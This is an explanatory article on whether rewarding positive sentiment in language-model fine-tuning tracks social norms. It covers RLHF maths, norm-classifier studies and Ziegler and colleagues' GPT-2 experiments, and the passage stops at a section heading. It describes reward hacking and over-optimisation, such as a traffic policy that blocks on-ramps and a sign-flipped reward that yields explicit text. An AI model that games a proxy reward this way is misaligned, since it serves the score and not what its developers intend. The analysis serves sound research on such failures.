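# Proxies in reward learning for language models: does optimising a measurable attribute track the intended normative target?

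## What are the proxy, the target and the training method?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and drawing from them. Reward learning is a way of adjusting such a model after its first training. Developers score the model's outputs, or build a second program that scores them, and then change the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. What they want is often hard to measure, decent behaviour for instance, so they score something easier: positive sentiment, low toxicity, a warm tone, a user's heart emoji. Two invented story sentences show how the easy measure and the real aim can come apart:

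> Colin copied his neighbour's exam, won the prize and laughed all the way home.

> Ruth wept as she told her brother that she had lost his savings, and she begged him to forgive her.

Counting happy and unhappy words ranks Colin's sentence above Ruth's, but most people would say that Ruth is the one behaving well.

The *target* is what the developers want the model's output to do, which here is to follow a social or ethical norm. A *norm* is a shared standard of what people ought to do, which can differ from what they like or usually do. A *proxy* is a measurable attribute that developers reward in place of the target. *Sentiment* is the positive or negative feeling in a text, as scored by a person, a word list or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories).

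In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) use "non-normative" for behaviour that fails a standard shared within a group or society. They add that such behaviour need not be immoral. *Non-normative text* is text that describes or performs such behaviour, so the label covers acts as different as describing a murder in a novel and insulting someone in a chat window. Their standard came from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which one boy always misbehaves and the other never does, so it reflects the manners of the society that produced it.

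Peng and colleagues give two reasons for using sentiment as a proxy for norms: people tend to assume that bad behaviour comes with negative feeling, and labelled sentiment data is easy to get. They doubt the assumption. Researchers were already using sentiment as a training signal before they tried to align models with human values. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that none of the 22 from 2014 to 2019 had values as a target. Those papers targeted preferences, and because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, some used signals already present in conversations, such as the sentiment or length of a reply. Later work also targeted values, but often didn't clearly distinguish what people prefer from what they think is right.

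### Four meanings of "positive sentiment"

Mohammad (2020) recounts in *Sentiment Analysis* that automatic sentiment analysis developed around customer reviews. A single score works reasonably well for reviews, since a pleased customer usually writes positive words about a good product and recommends it. In stories and conversations, "positive" can refer to the tone of the text, the mood of the events, the reader's reaction or the writer's approval of an act, and these don't always match.

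*Tone* is the feeling in the wording, and *the mood of the events* is whether the things described are happy or unhappy. The two can differ in a flat news sentence such as "The war has created millions of refugees", which *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) includes among its hard cases. The event is terrible, but the wording gives no sign of the speaker's feelings, so people asked to label the sentence do not know whether to mark it negative or neutral. Wording can also be gloomy without ill will. When Finland beat Russia at ice hockey in the 2014 Winter Olympics, most tweets reported that Russia had lost rather than that Finland had won, because Russia was the host and attention was on its team.

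*Reaction* is what the reader or user feels, and it varies between readers. In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had crowd workers rate about 10,000 English sentences twice, once for the writer's emotion and once for the emotion an average reader would feel. They give the example of a headline reporting that Italy has beaten France in the World Cup final. The journalist may feel nothing, while Italian and French readers feel opposite emotions.

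Word lists in particular are a poor guide to how readers react. Su, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LitArc-Bench*, asked 81 adults in Beijing to read literary excerpts in seven short steps and rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after each one. Across 39 excerpts, the median correlation between a Chinese emotion word list and the readers' average ratings was only 0.259. Readers' feelings can differ from the tone of the words, as when a threat is lifted in grim language or a cheerful announcement makes them uneasy. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-sol, which rated the same excerpts step by step without seeing ahead, reached 0.725. Better instruments than word lists therefore exist, at least for this small group of readers, but they still measure only feeling, and a reader can thoroughly enjoy Colin's afternoon.

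*Approval* is the writer's judgement that an act, a person or a cause is good. Researchers call it stance when they measure it towards a named topic. *Stance Detection (2023)* gives the example of a tweet reading "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is joyful in tone but hostile to Trump. Conversely, someone who writes that they are sad Hillary Clinton lost is negative in tone but supports her.

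Data from tweets also suggest that tone and approval are separate. For *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label each of over 4,000 tweets for stance on one of five topics, including atheism and the legalisation of abortion. A few months later, they had the tweets labelled for sentiment, without showing the topic. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020) compared the two sets of labels and found that about 35% of the tweets in favour of a topic had positive sentiment, as did about 33% of the tweets against one. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.12. The link may well be tighter in fiction, since these tweets are about contested politics, where people on every side usually complain, and the topics are causes and a politician rather than acts like cheating. Even so, the figures show that tone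 can't be assumed to measure approval without checking.

Approval comes closest to the target but falls short because it expresses one speaker's view, which can conflict with the group's norm. For example, a writer who describes Colin cheating and adds that he deserved every mark he got is approving of cheating, even if the group condemns it.

A reward labelled "positive sentiment" usually blends several of these. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked labellers to pick the "most positive and happy continuation" of a story, taking into account how the characters feel, how the narrator sounds and how happy the events are. Each choice therefore combined tone and events. The paper also told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative even when its attitude was positive, which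 adds a normative judgement to a question about mood. The instructions don't cover a character who cheats and is happy, so a labeller who followed them would probably pick Colin over Ruth.

### From choices to a trained model

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used these labels to train a model to continue stories cheerfully. Their procedure is still the basic pattern of preference-based fine-tuning, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. The original model is denoted $\rho$. The *policy* $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs, and it starts as a copy of $\rho$.

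First, the original model receives an opening passage $x$ and writes four continuations, $y_0$ to $y_3$. A person reads them and picks the best, $b$. The team had initially asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as training went on. Picking the best continuation avoids that problem. Most later projects show two outputs at a time, though Kirk and colleagues found some that show up to nine.

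Next the developers fit a *reward model* $r$, a model that learns to predict human choices or reactions and whose score then serves as the reward. It gives each continuation a number, and a formula called the softmax turns the numbers into predicted probabilities of being chosen:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}, \qquad \text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log P(b)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the recorded choices. (The published formula leaves out the minus sign.) Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The predicted chance that a person picks the first continuation is 61%, and the chance that they pick the third is 8%. The loss is about 0.5 if the person picks the first and about 2.5 if they pick the third. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of continuations that people chose relative to the ones they passed over. Adding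 ten to all four scores changes no probability, so only the differences between scores matter. The reward model has no access to the reasons for a choice. If labellers chose the kinder story because it was kind, and the kinder stories also had happier words, a score based on happy words fits those choices equally well.

In the last step the policy writes continuations, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high scorers more likely. The algorithm works on a modified reward:

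$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the policy matches the original model and grows as the policy diverges from it. If the policy writes a continuation ten times as often as the original model does, the penalty for that continuation is about 2.3 times $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the stories coherent and on topic, which their labellers did not judge, and partly to keep the policy's outputs similar to the texts the reward model was trained on.

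For a given prompt, the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the average of $R$ shows why it holds. The average becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$, which doesn't depend on the policy, minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. A divergence is never negative, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ matches $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ exactly.

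Training multiplies the original model's probability for each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The number $\beta$ sets how steep the growth is. With a large $\beta$, the policy stays close to the original model. As $\beta$ shrinks, the penalty for departing from the original model falls and the same difference in reward changes the probabilities more, until nearly all the probability is on the highest-scoring text that the original model could have written.

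In a toy case, suppose the original model continues an opening in one of three ways: a miserable theft (sentiment score 0), a pleasantly told act of kindness (score 1), or Colin's gleeful cheating (score 2). Only the act of kindness meets the norm.

| | Miserable theft | Pleasant kindness | Gleeful cheating | Average sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% | 0.70 |
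| Best policy, β = 1 | 14.9% | 69.4% | 15.7% | 1.01 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 4.7% | 59.0% | 36.3% | 1.32 |
| Best policy, β = 0.2 | under 0.1% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 1.92 |

The objective does not include the target. The penalty increases with distance from the original model, so it does not discourage writing about happy cheats if the original model already does this.

Other sources of reward can replace the human choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still gives the KL-penalised objective as the standard one. It describes rewards from human choices, AI judges and automatic checkers such as software tests as proxies, or simplified stand-ins for what the developers want. A sentiment classifier or a count of heart emojis can also serve as the reward in this objective.

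### Agreement before and after training

The toy case also shows that a proxy can agree with the target on the original model's outputs but diverge from it under heavy training. Sentiment and norm-following have a correlation of 0.66 among the original model's outputs, so a check on ordinary samples would have been encouraging. Light training is consistent with that check, raising the share of norm-following text from 60% to 69%. Heavier training cuts the share to 7.5% while the sentiment score keeps climbing.

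Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definitions on this split. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, meaning the system before optimisation. *Reward hacking* broadly means scoring well on the proxy in ways that do not serve the target. They define it as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives like a human. A policy that maximises average speed learns to block the motorway on-ramps with parked cars, so that traffic already on the motorway moves quickly while everyone else waits indefinitely.

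*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier, stricter definition, under which a proxy was "unhackable" only if raising it could never lower the true reward. Almost no useful proxy meets this standard. The correlation test admits the proxies that people use in practice, but passing it guarantees nothing about what happens once training starts.

Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a language-model experiment, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The original language model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training on the small reward model without a penalty lowered that score to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81. The larger reward model is also a proxy for human judgement, and the team found that a policy could exploit it too with enough optimisation.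 The experiment therefore shows two proxies diverging under training, but doesn't establish how either relates to a norm.

An exact relation connects the two questions. As $\beta$ is gradually lowered for a given prompt, the best policy's average target score changes with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and target (their tendency to rise and fall together) among that policy's current outputs. The average proxy score changes at a rate equal to its own variance, so it cannot fall. By checking ordinary text, developers can measure the covariance at the starting point and predict whether the target score will rise or fall at the first step. Every later step depends on text that the original model seldom wrote. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where a rising proxy score still improves the target, and on this account it begins where the covariance turns negative.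 In the toy case that happens just above $\beta = 1$, when the sentiment score is only about half of its maximum.

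## How far do sentiment and social norms agree in ordinary text?

Measuring the covariance between sentiment and the norm at the starting point requires sentences labelled for both. Sentiment labels were plentiful. *SentiBench* (2015), which compared 24 ready-made sentiment tools, used eighteen existing datasets of tweets, comments and reviews, with more than 60,000 labelled messages in total. Some of those labels took almost no work to collect, since film reviews often come with the writer's own rating. Norm labels were scarce, because people don't usually state a judgement of the acts they describe.

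### Norm labels from a comic strip

In *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the children's magazine *Highlights*, Goofus is the boy who misbehaves, so the character's name serves as a norm label and nobody has to annotate the text. For *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,387 short texts from the strips of 1995 to 2017. They replaced both names with pronouns so that a classifier could not use the names to identify the label, then trained on 832 texts and tested on the other 555. Their best classifier, a version of the small language model BERT, labelled 94% of the test texts correctly.

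That figure may overstate the model's accuracy. The same kind of model, trained on a subset of 655 texts from strips with usable pictures, reached only 73% on held-out texts. The 177 extra training examples seem unlikely to explain the 21-point difference, so the larger collection may contain stock phrasing that identifies the characters.

The labels are also coarse, because they record that an act is wrong but not which norm it breaks. Al Nahian and colleagues asked 150 crowd workers which of 27 principles each of 400 strip panels upheld or violated. The workers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, so people who agree that Goofus is misbehaving can still disagree about which norm he is breaking.

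Members of the same group had trained the first classifiers of this kind in 2019 and tried them on two unrelated tasks with little or no further training. Peng and colleagues then applied the approach to text that had little to do with children's manners. Compared with human judgements, their norm classifier mislabelled about 12% of the sentences from a science-fiction corpus and about 18% of the science-fiction sentences generated by the language model GPT-2. Across their data sets, its accuracy on generated text ranged from 81% to 90%. This is respectable for a method that started from a children's comic, and accurate enough to make a comparison with sentiment worthwhile.

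### The comparison with a word list

For the sentiment side, Peng and colleagues used SentiWordNet, a large word list that gives each group of synonyms a positive, a negative and an objective score. They took 300 sentences from their corpus and 300 generated ones, and labelled each sentence with both tools. A match means that a norm-following sentence came out positive or a norm-breaking one came out negative. The labels matched in 53.08% of cases and conflicted in 46.92%. The sentences in this table are invented to show what belongs in each cell:

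| | Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the norm | *Match:* Priya smiled and saved the biggest slice of cake for the new girl. | *Conflict:* Ruth wept as she told her brother that she had lost his savings. |
| Breaks the norm | *Conflict:* Colin copied his neighbour's exam, won the prize and laughed all the way home. | *Match:* Martin screamed at the waiter and smashed his plate. |

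If each tool had split the sentences evenly and the labels had nothing to do with each other, they would have matched half the time. With even splits, a match rate of 53.08% implies a correlation of 0.06. In a sample of about 600 sentences, luck alone can easily move a match rate by four points in either direction, so this result is hard to distinguish from no relation at all. (The percentages cannot come from exactly 600 sentences, since 318 matches would give 53.00% and 319 would give 53.17%. Perhaps some sentences dropped out because the word list scored them as neutral.)

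Uneven splits would change the correlation. Let $p$ be the share of sentences that the classifier labels norm-following and $q$ the share that the word list labels positive. Then

$$\text{match rate} = pq + (1-p)(1-q) + 2\,\text{cov}$$

where the first two terms are the matches expected by chance and cov is the covariance of the two labels. The table below holds the match rate at 53.08% and varies the splits.

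| Labelled norm-following | Labelled positive | Matches expected by chance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | −0.12 |
| 70% | 30% | 42% | 0.26 |

No split allows a correlation above 0.36. Reaching 0.36 would require an extreme pattern, such as a classifier that labels 73% of the sentences norm-following and a word list that marks only 27% positive, all of them within that 73%. Even then, the agreement would be well below the 0.66 in the toy case about Colin.

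### Could mistakes by the tools explain the conflict?

Two tools can disagree because they measure different things or because one of them is bad at its job. Suppose for the sake of argument that sentiment and norms coincide perfectly, so that every norm-following sentence really is positive and every norm-breaking one really is negative. The labels could then conflict only where exactly one tool made a mistake, and the conflict rate could not exceed the sum of the two error rates:

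$$0.4692 \le e_{\text{norm}} + e_{\text{sentiment}}$$

If the norm classifier's 18% error rate on generated sentences held for the whole sample, the word list would have to be wrong on at least 29% of sentences. But half of the sample came from the corpus, where the classifier did better. If the classifier's error rate averaged 15% across the sample, the word list would have to be wrong on at least 32%.

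SentiWordNet often misclassifies sentiment. *SentiBench* compared its labels with human ones, first using only positive and negative messages. Among the messages it could classify, SentiWordNet got 21% and 27% wrong in two sets of tweets, 38% in comments from the news site Digg and 43% in comments from the BBC. It ranked twentieth of 24 tools on this task. When neutral was added as a third option, its error rate ranged from 44% to 68% across four datasets. None of these texts is fiction, so its error rate on science-fiction sentences could be higher or lower.

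The inequality is generous to the sceptic, however, because it assumes that the two tools never slip on the same sentence. If their mistakes fell independently, some would cancel out, and the conflict rate would be

$$e_{\text{norm}}(1-e_{\text{sentiment}}) + e_{\text{sentiment}}(1-e_{\text{norm}})$$

Setting this equal to 0.4692 gives a word-list error of about 45%, whether the norm classifier's error is 12% or 18%. That is slightly worse than SentiWordNet's poorest two-way result and close to the 50% error expected from random guessing.

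Errors in the word list could explain all the disagreement between the sentiment and norm labels, but only if the list was nearly useless on these sentences. In that case, its labels would have matched any other set of labels about half the time, even a perfect record of the norms. The experiment is good evidence that SentiWordNet would make a poor reward for norm-following, but much weaker evidence about sentiment itself, because a better measure of sentiment might have agreed with the norm classifier more often.

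### A better sentiment model on the same comics

Five years later, Al Nahian and colleagues ran a ready-made sentiment classifier, built on a compact version of BERT and trained on film reviews, over the comic-strip test texts. This removes much of the earlier uncertainty, because the norm labels came from the strip itself and the sentiment labels came from a model that processes whole sentences. The two sets of labels matched on 62.46% of the texts, and their Matthews correlation coefficient (the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no labels) was 0.26.

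If "normative" is the positive class, as is conventional, the other published scores imply that the sentiment model labelled about 52% of Gallant's texts positive and about 27% of Goofus's. If a developer kept only the texts labelled positive, two thirds of them would show good behaviour, up from about half in the whole set, but nearly half of the texts showing good behaviour would be discarded. If the science-fiction sentences were evenly split between normative and non-normative, filtering them with the word list would raise the normative share from 50% to 53%.

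Sentiment and norms could coincide here only if the sentiment model mislabelled the sentiment of more than 37% of the comic texts. That error rate seems high for a classifier that Al Nahian and colleagues count among the state of the art, but it is possible. The model was trained on film reviews, which are full of opinion, whereas many comic captions are flat. In one, for example, Gallant studies before watching television. A classifier with only the labels "positive" and "negative" must apply one of them to that sentence, and the choice may be nearly arbitrary.

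Newer language models still make some sentiment errors. Messerschmidt, Abbas and Fridgen (2026) examined film reviews on which language models and people disagreed about sentiment. Some disagreements came from sarcasm and double negatives. Others depended on who was speaking to whom. For example, calling a film "childish" may be praise if the audience is young and a complaint if it isn't.

The clean way to separate tool error from a real difference between the concepts is to have people label the same texts for both. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, by Sheng, Chang and colleagues, used hand-annotated text from language models to test whether sentiment could stand in for *regard*, meaning how favourably a text presents a demographic group. Applied to *Goofus & Gallant*, the same design would show how much of the 37% comes from the tool misreading mood, and how much comes from bad behaviour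 in cheerful texts and good behaviour in unhappy ones.

Sentiment and social norms would sometimes conflict however much the classifiers improved. Al Nahian and colleagues mention a boy who says "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry." This kind of example is hard for their norm classifier because breaking the camera is a lapse but admitting it is commendable. It is easier for a sentiment classifier because the sentence is plainly unhappy. But the classifier's confident result reflects the damage and the boy's regret, and does not help decide whether he behaved well.

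On this evidence, the relation between sentiment and norms in stories is probably positive but weak. The estimate of 0.26 deserves more weight than the 0.06 because it uses a better sentiment model and norm labels that don't depend on another classifier. However, it comes from a single comic strip about children's manners, where the stakes are low. Sentiment and norms may well be more closely related in stories about murder and rescue, because serious wrongs are usually described in negative language.

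### Shame, pride and disapproval

Sentiment and social norms agree weakly partly because sentiment labels group different kinds of feeling together. A widow's grief and a thief's shame both count as negative, but only the shame relates to a norm. Several lines of research suggest that feelings about conduct should be better markers of norms than general mood.

Shame is an obvious candidate for a sentiment that tracks social norms. *On the biological and cultural evolution of shame* (2014) treats it as an honest signal because people cannot easily control its outward signs, so others can use them to judge who is trustworthy. Shame can also be strong when nobody is threatening punishment. *Normative Feeling* (2024) recounts how the psychologist Stanley Milgram had his students ask strangers on the subway to give up their seats. Milgram tried it too, and reported feeling as if he were about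 to die. His dread came from breaking a social rule. Asking for a seat does little harm, and a reader who looked only for suffering or cruelty would see nothing wrong with it.

Shame has two drawbacks as a marker of wrongdoing. First, some wrongdoers feel none. Colin, for example, laughs all the way home. The 2014 paper points out that shamelessness has evolutionary advantages, since it lets people cheat and enjoy public goods without contributing to them. Second, shame often attaches to an earlier act. Ruth is ashamed of losing the money, but in the sentence she is confessing, which is the right thing to do. A detector that penalised every mention of shame would teach a model to avoid apologies. Shame is better evidence that a norm is relevant than that the character is breaking one now.

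Pride, which seems the natural counterpart, has a similar weakness. People take pride in keeping a promise, but also in winning, as Colin might when he shows his parents his prize.

Onlookers' disapproval avoids some of this because it doesn't depend on the wrongdoer's conscience. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) examines online content creators' practice of pinning inappropriate comments to the top of the discussion so that their audience will see them and respond. Drawing on earlier research, the paper describes public shaming as a way to mark the boundaries of acceptable conduct. The shamed commenter learns that violations have consequences, and onlookers learn the community's norm. If Colin's classmates found out about his cheating and were disgusted, their disgust would mark it as wrong however happy he was.

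But disapproval isn't always a reliable guide either. The same paper distinguishes shaming as a social sanction from shaming as harassment, and in a pile-on the people expressing disapproval may be behaving badly themselves. Onlookers also disapprove of things that break no norm, such as a losing team or an ugly hat. Disapproval is a useful marker only when it is directed at a particular act and comes from people who share the relevant standard.

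By that stage the feeling is almost a norm judgement, and some researchers collect such judgements directly. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) collects "rules of thumb", which it defines as evaluative judgements of a social norm that a situation brings to mind. For Colin, one might be "It's wrong to copy someone else's answers in an exam." The collection has 292,000 annotated items, according to Al Nahian and colleagues. Unlike a score for overall mood, a label of this kind can separate Ruth's loss of the money from her decision to confess.

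There is a good argument for using feelings more specific than positive or negative sentiment, but it rests mainly on how people use shame and disapproval to enforce norms. A direct test would score the same stories for sentiment, shame and onlookers' disapproval, and compare each score with human norm labels. Identifying who disapproves of which act, and by what standard, would probably take nearly as much work as labelling the norm, whereas sentiment was attractive because it had already been labelled. Some philosophers consider feelings such as disapproval the source of moral judgement, but even on that view it matters whose feeling it is and what it is about.

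### Moral judgement and sentiment in language models

Developers can get norm labels more cheaply by asking a large language model directly whether an act is acceptable. This helps only if the model's moral judgements reflect more than the sentiment it detects in the text. Research from 2026 suggests that a model's judgements of morality and sentiment are distinct but not fully independent.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) concerns models that confuse different kinds of good, so that a sentence's moral content affects how they rate its grammar or the economic value of what it describes. One possible explanation is that these models react mainly to how pleasant the content is rather than to its morality. To check, the researchers used morally neutral items that varied in pleasantness. If pleasantness were responsible, these items should have produced the same confusion.

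For grammar, sentiment and social norms mostly did not agree; the only exception was Gemma-3 4B. In all 11 models compared, the correlation with pleasantness was smaller than the correlation with moral content, averaging 0.18 against 0.37, so the models were responding to something in the moral sentences beyond their pleasantness. The results for economic value were less clear, with pleasantness correlating significantly with the economic ratings in 8 of the 19 models that had shown the moral effect.

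The researchers also found it hard to write moral and immoral scenarios that were equally pleasant, because scenarios about right and wrong carry sentiment of their own. They reduced the association by adding pleasant clauses to immoral scenarios and unpleasant clauses to moral ones. That they had to do this deliberately supports the view that sentiment and moral judgement agree to some extent in ordinary descriptions of right and wrong.

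*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows the influence of mood on moral ratings more directly. Inducing a positive emotion made most of the models tested rate acts as more acceptable, and inducing a negative one lowered their ratings. The same pattern appeared in a second set of scenarios, about justice. Smaller models shifted noticeably more than larger ones from the same families, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were less sensitive than the rest. Gemini-3-Flash's ratings fell slightly after positive emotions. Only one of the human annotators showed the full pattern that most of the models did, so the models weren't simply reproducing a human habit.

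If a cheerful mood makes a model more lenient when it judges norms, its labels will partly reflect sentiment. Sentiment and norms will then appear to agree more than they do, which could falsely reassure a developer. The effect would be worst for small models, which are also the cheapest to run over large amounts of text. Comparing the model's labels with human labels on a sample would show how large the distortion is.

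Another option is to look for a signal inside the network instead of relying on the model's stated opinion. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested whether components that seem to represent morality in 14 models really do. Removing certain attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another, reduced the models' preference between paired sentences by a fifth to a quarter. But the reduction was at least as large for pairs about other norms as for pairs about morality, and the models also needed these heads for purely descriptive pairs. In the components the researchers measured, all the judgements ran through a shared pathway.

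The study also used "twins", which describe the same harm but differ in who bears it. Harming somebody else is a moral matter, while harming oneself is merely imprudent. Neurons that the researchers had chosen because they responded to a moral difference tracked the harm more than the moral standard. A simple classifier could still tell the moral twin from the prudential one using the internal states of each of the 14 models, so the information about the standard was present.

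An internal "moral" score could therefore measure how much harm a sentence describes, which is closely tied to how pleasant or unpleasant the events are. Developers who chose such a score to avoid the weaknesses of sentiment might reintroduce some of them. Ruth's sentence describes a real harm, the loss of her brother's savings, so a score that tracked harm would penalise her for confessing.

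## What happens when a language model is trained to write positively?

Sentiment and norms are only weakly linked in ordinary text, but we can't infer from this what a model will write once it is trained to be more positive. Ziegler and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2019. They used the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by today's standards, and first trained it further on a collection of books so that it would write like a novelist. Then they gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and had it add 24 more, about a sentence or two.

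### Two rewards for cheerful stories

One reward was the log odds that a text was positive, as estimated by a classifier the team had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Log odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, and log odds of 8 to 99.97%. The paper calls this "mock" sentiment because the classifier stands in for a human labeller. The researchers know the true reward exactly, so they can check how well training does. In trials with a smaller GPT-2, a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked almost as well as direct access to the classifier.

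The other reward came from people's choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation. Besides written instructions, the labellers had about 50 examples labelled by the researchers. Five thousand choices were enough. A policy trained on 20,000 won only 52% of comparisons against one trained on 5,000, and collecting fresh choices during training made no difference. The paper's tentative explanation is that a model that has learned to predict text needs very few examples to recognise sentiment.

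The team adjusted the KL penalty during training so that the policy's divergence from the original model settled at 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). This was a substantial change, equal to the divergence of a policy that wrote only the most positive 1 in 22,000 of the original model's continuations.

For the final test, three labellers compared the models' continuations of each of 1,024 new excerpts. The majority preferred the policy trained on human choices to the original model in 88% of cases, and to the policy trained on the Amazon classifier in 77%. The paper also prints three continuations from each model for three randomly chosen excerpts. This table gives one of each, some cut short.

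| Opening | Original model | Trained on the Amazon classifier | Trained on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn begins a story about a local politician. | "He was running for the supreme court and his campaign was violent." | "He was a real hero to the people in town." | "He was a good man, with a great smile" |
| Pearl and two companions go to the police to help some terrified villagers. | "Hello, can I help you?" | "He looked up at the three with a friendly smile." | "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales" |
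| Ailia rises to her feet in front of Gunnar, as calmly as she can. | "I will not fight." | "I love this. I love this whole room." | "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." |

In the last row, the classifier-trained policy sounds like a satisfied hotel guest, which is consistent with its reward having come from product reviews. The policy trained on human choices writes about happy characters, in line with the labelling instructions. It also relies heavily on smiles, which appear in seven of its nine printed continuations, compared with two of the nine from the classifier-trained policy and none from the original model.

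Smiles are a reasonable sign of a happy scene, but they don't always suit the situation. A constable whose eyes twinkle while visitors tell him about terrified villagers is more cheerful than one who asks how he can help, but his response is probably less appropriate. Ziegler and colleagues did not instruct labellers to judge whether the cheerfulness was appropriate. They also did not score the stories for norm-following, so we don't know how often the trained policy wrote scenes with misplaced cheerfulness.

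Labellers often disagreed even about mood. When two of them judged the same four continuations, they picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, that is 17% for the labellers and 49% for the authors. For agreement between an author and a labeller, the paper's appendix gives 44% but its main text gives 38%. Agreement was limited partly because the four continuations were often similar. A reward model can still learn from such noisy choices, because individual quirks tend to cancel out, leaving the cues that most labellers respond to. This averaging is likely to preserve obvious cues like a smile, but it may lose subtler judgements about whether the smile is fitting.

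The 88% figure is also hard to interpret because the people who judged the finished policy came from the same workforce as those whose choices had trained it. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since it shows that the policy has fitted the labellers' judgements but not that those judgements capture what the researchers care about. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), reported that the labellers' preferences "did not always match our own". The clearest mismatch was in summarising, where labellers rewarded sentences copied from the source, apparently because copying is easy to check.

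The training is repeatable. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) rebuilt the code and obtained nearly identical learning curves, even though some of the original data had been lost or corrupted and the team had to substitute similar text. This result confirms that the method reliably raises the learned reward, but it gives no evidence about whether people would judge the stories better in any other respect.

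Ziegler and colleagues trained another policy to be "vividly descriptive", using the same procedure and a smaller divergence of 6 nats. Labellers were told to count only physical details, and they preferred this policy to the original in 86% of cases. There is no reason to expect vividness to track a norm, and the samples suggest what can happen when the reward does not depend on a scene's moral content. In one tender excerpt, a woman promises never to lie to a man. He grips her forearms in one continuation, "his fingers digging deep into her flesh", and kisses her forehead in another. Both are vivid, so the reward does little to favour the gentler one.

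### A norm inside the sentiment label

The sentiment instructions contained one norm, a rule against sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content. Under this rule, labelers had to choose a dull conversation over a cheerful sex scene. The rule has nothing to do with mood, but the reward model learned only from the labelers' choices and combined mood and decency into a single score.

A programming mistake revealed how much the rule mattered. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever the reward model scored lowest. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the net effect was a policy that sought low scores while staying close to natural language. In the notation used earlier, training was now heading towards

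$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which multiplies the probability of the worst-scoring texts instead of the best. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem after training had finished. They suggested that labellers should have a way to halt a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line.

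The reward evidently scored cheerful text highest and explicit text lowest, below even miserable text. If it had measured only mood, miserable text should have scored lowest, and the policy trained on the reversed reward should have written about funerals and betrayals.

The training formula helps explain why. A sad continuation sometimes wins, when the other three are sadder, and each win pulls its score up. A labeller who follows the rule never picks an explicit continuation over a clean one, so every such comparison pushes its score further down. An absolute prohibition can therefore end up at the extreme of a scale that is supposed to measure something else. (The paper's account of the bug mentions "very low ratings", so the team may still have been using its earlier scale of 1 to 10. On that scale, the rule would have put explicit text at the bottom directly.)

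Had the sign been correct, the policy would have avoided explicit text because labellers had a separate instruction to mark it down. An observer might have wrongly concluded that training for happiness also makes a model more decent. The instruction may also account for part of the 88% preference, if the original model sometimes wrote explicit scenes and labellers marked them down. It did little for other norms, such as the one against cheating.

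### From gibberish to weddings

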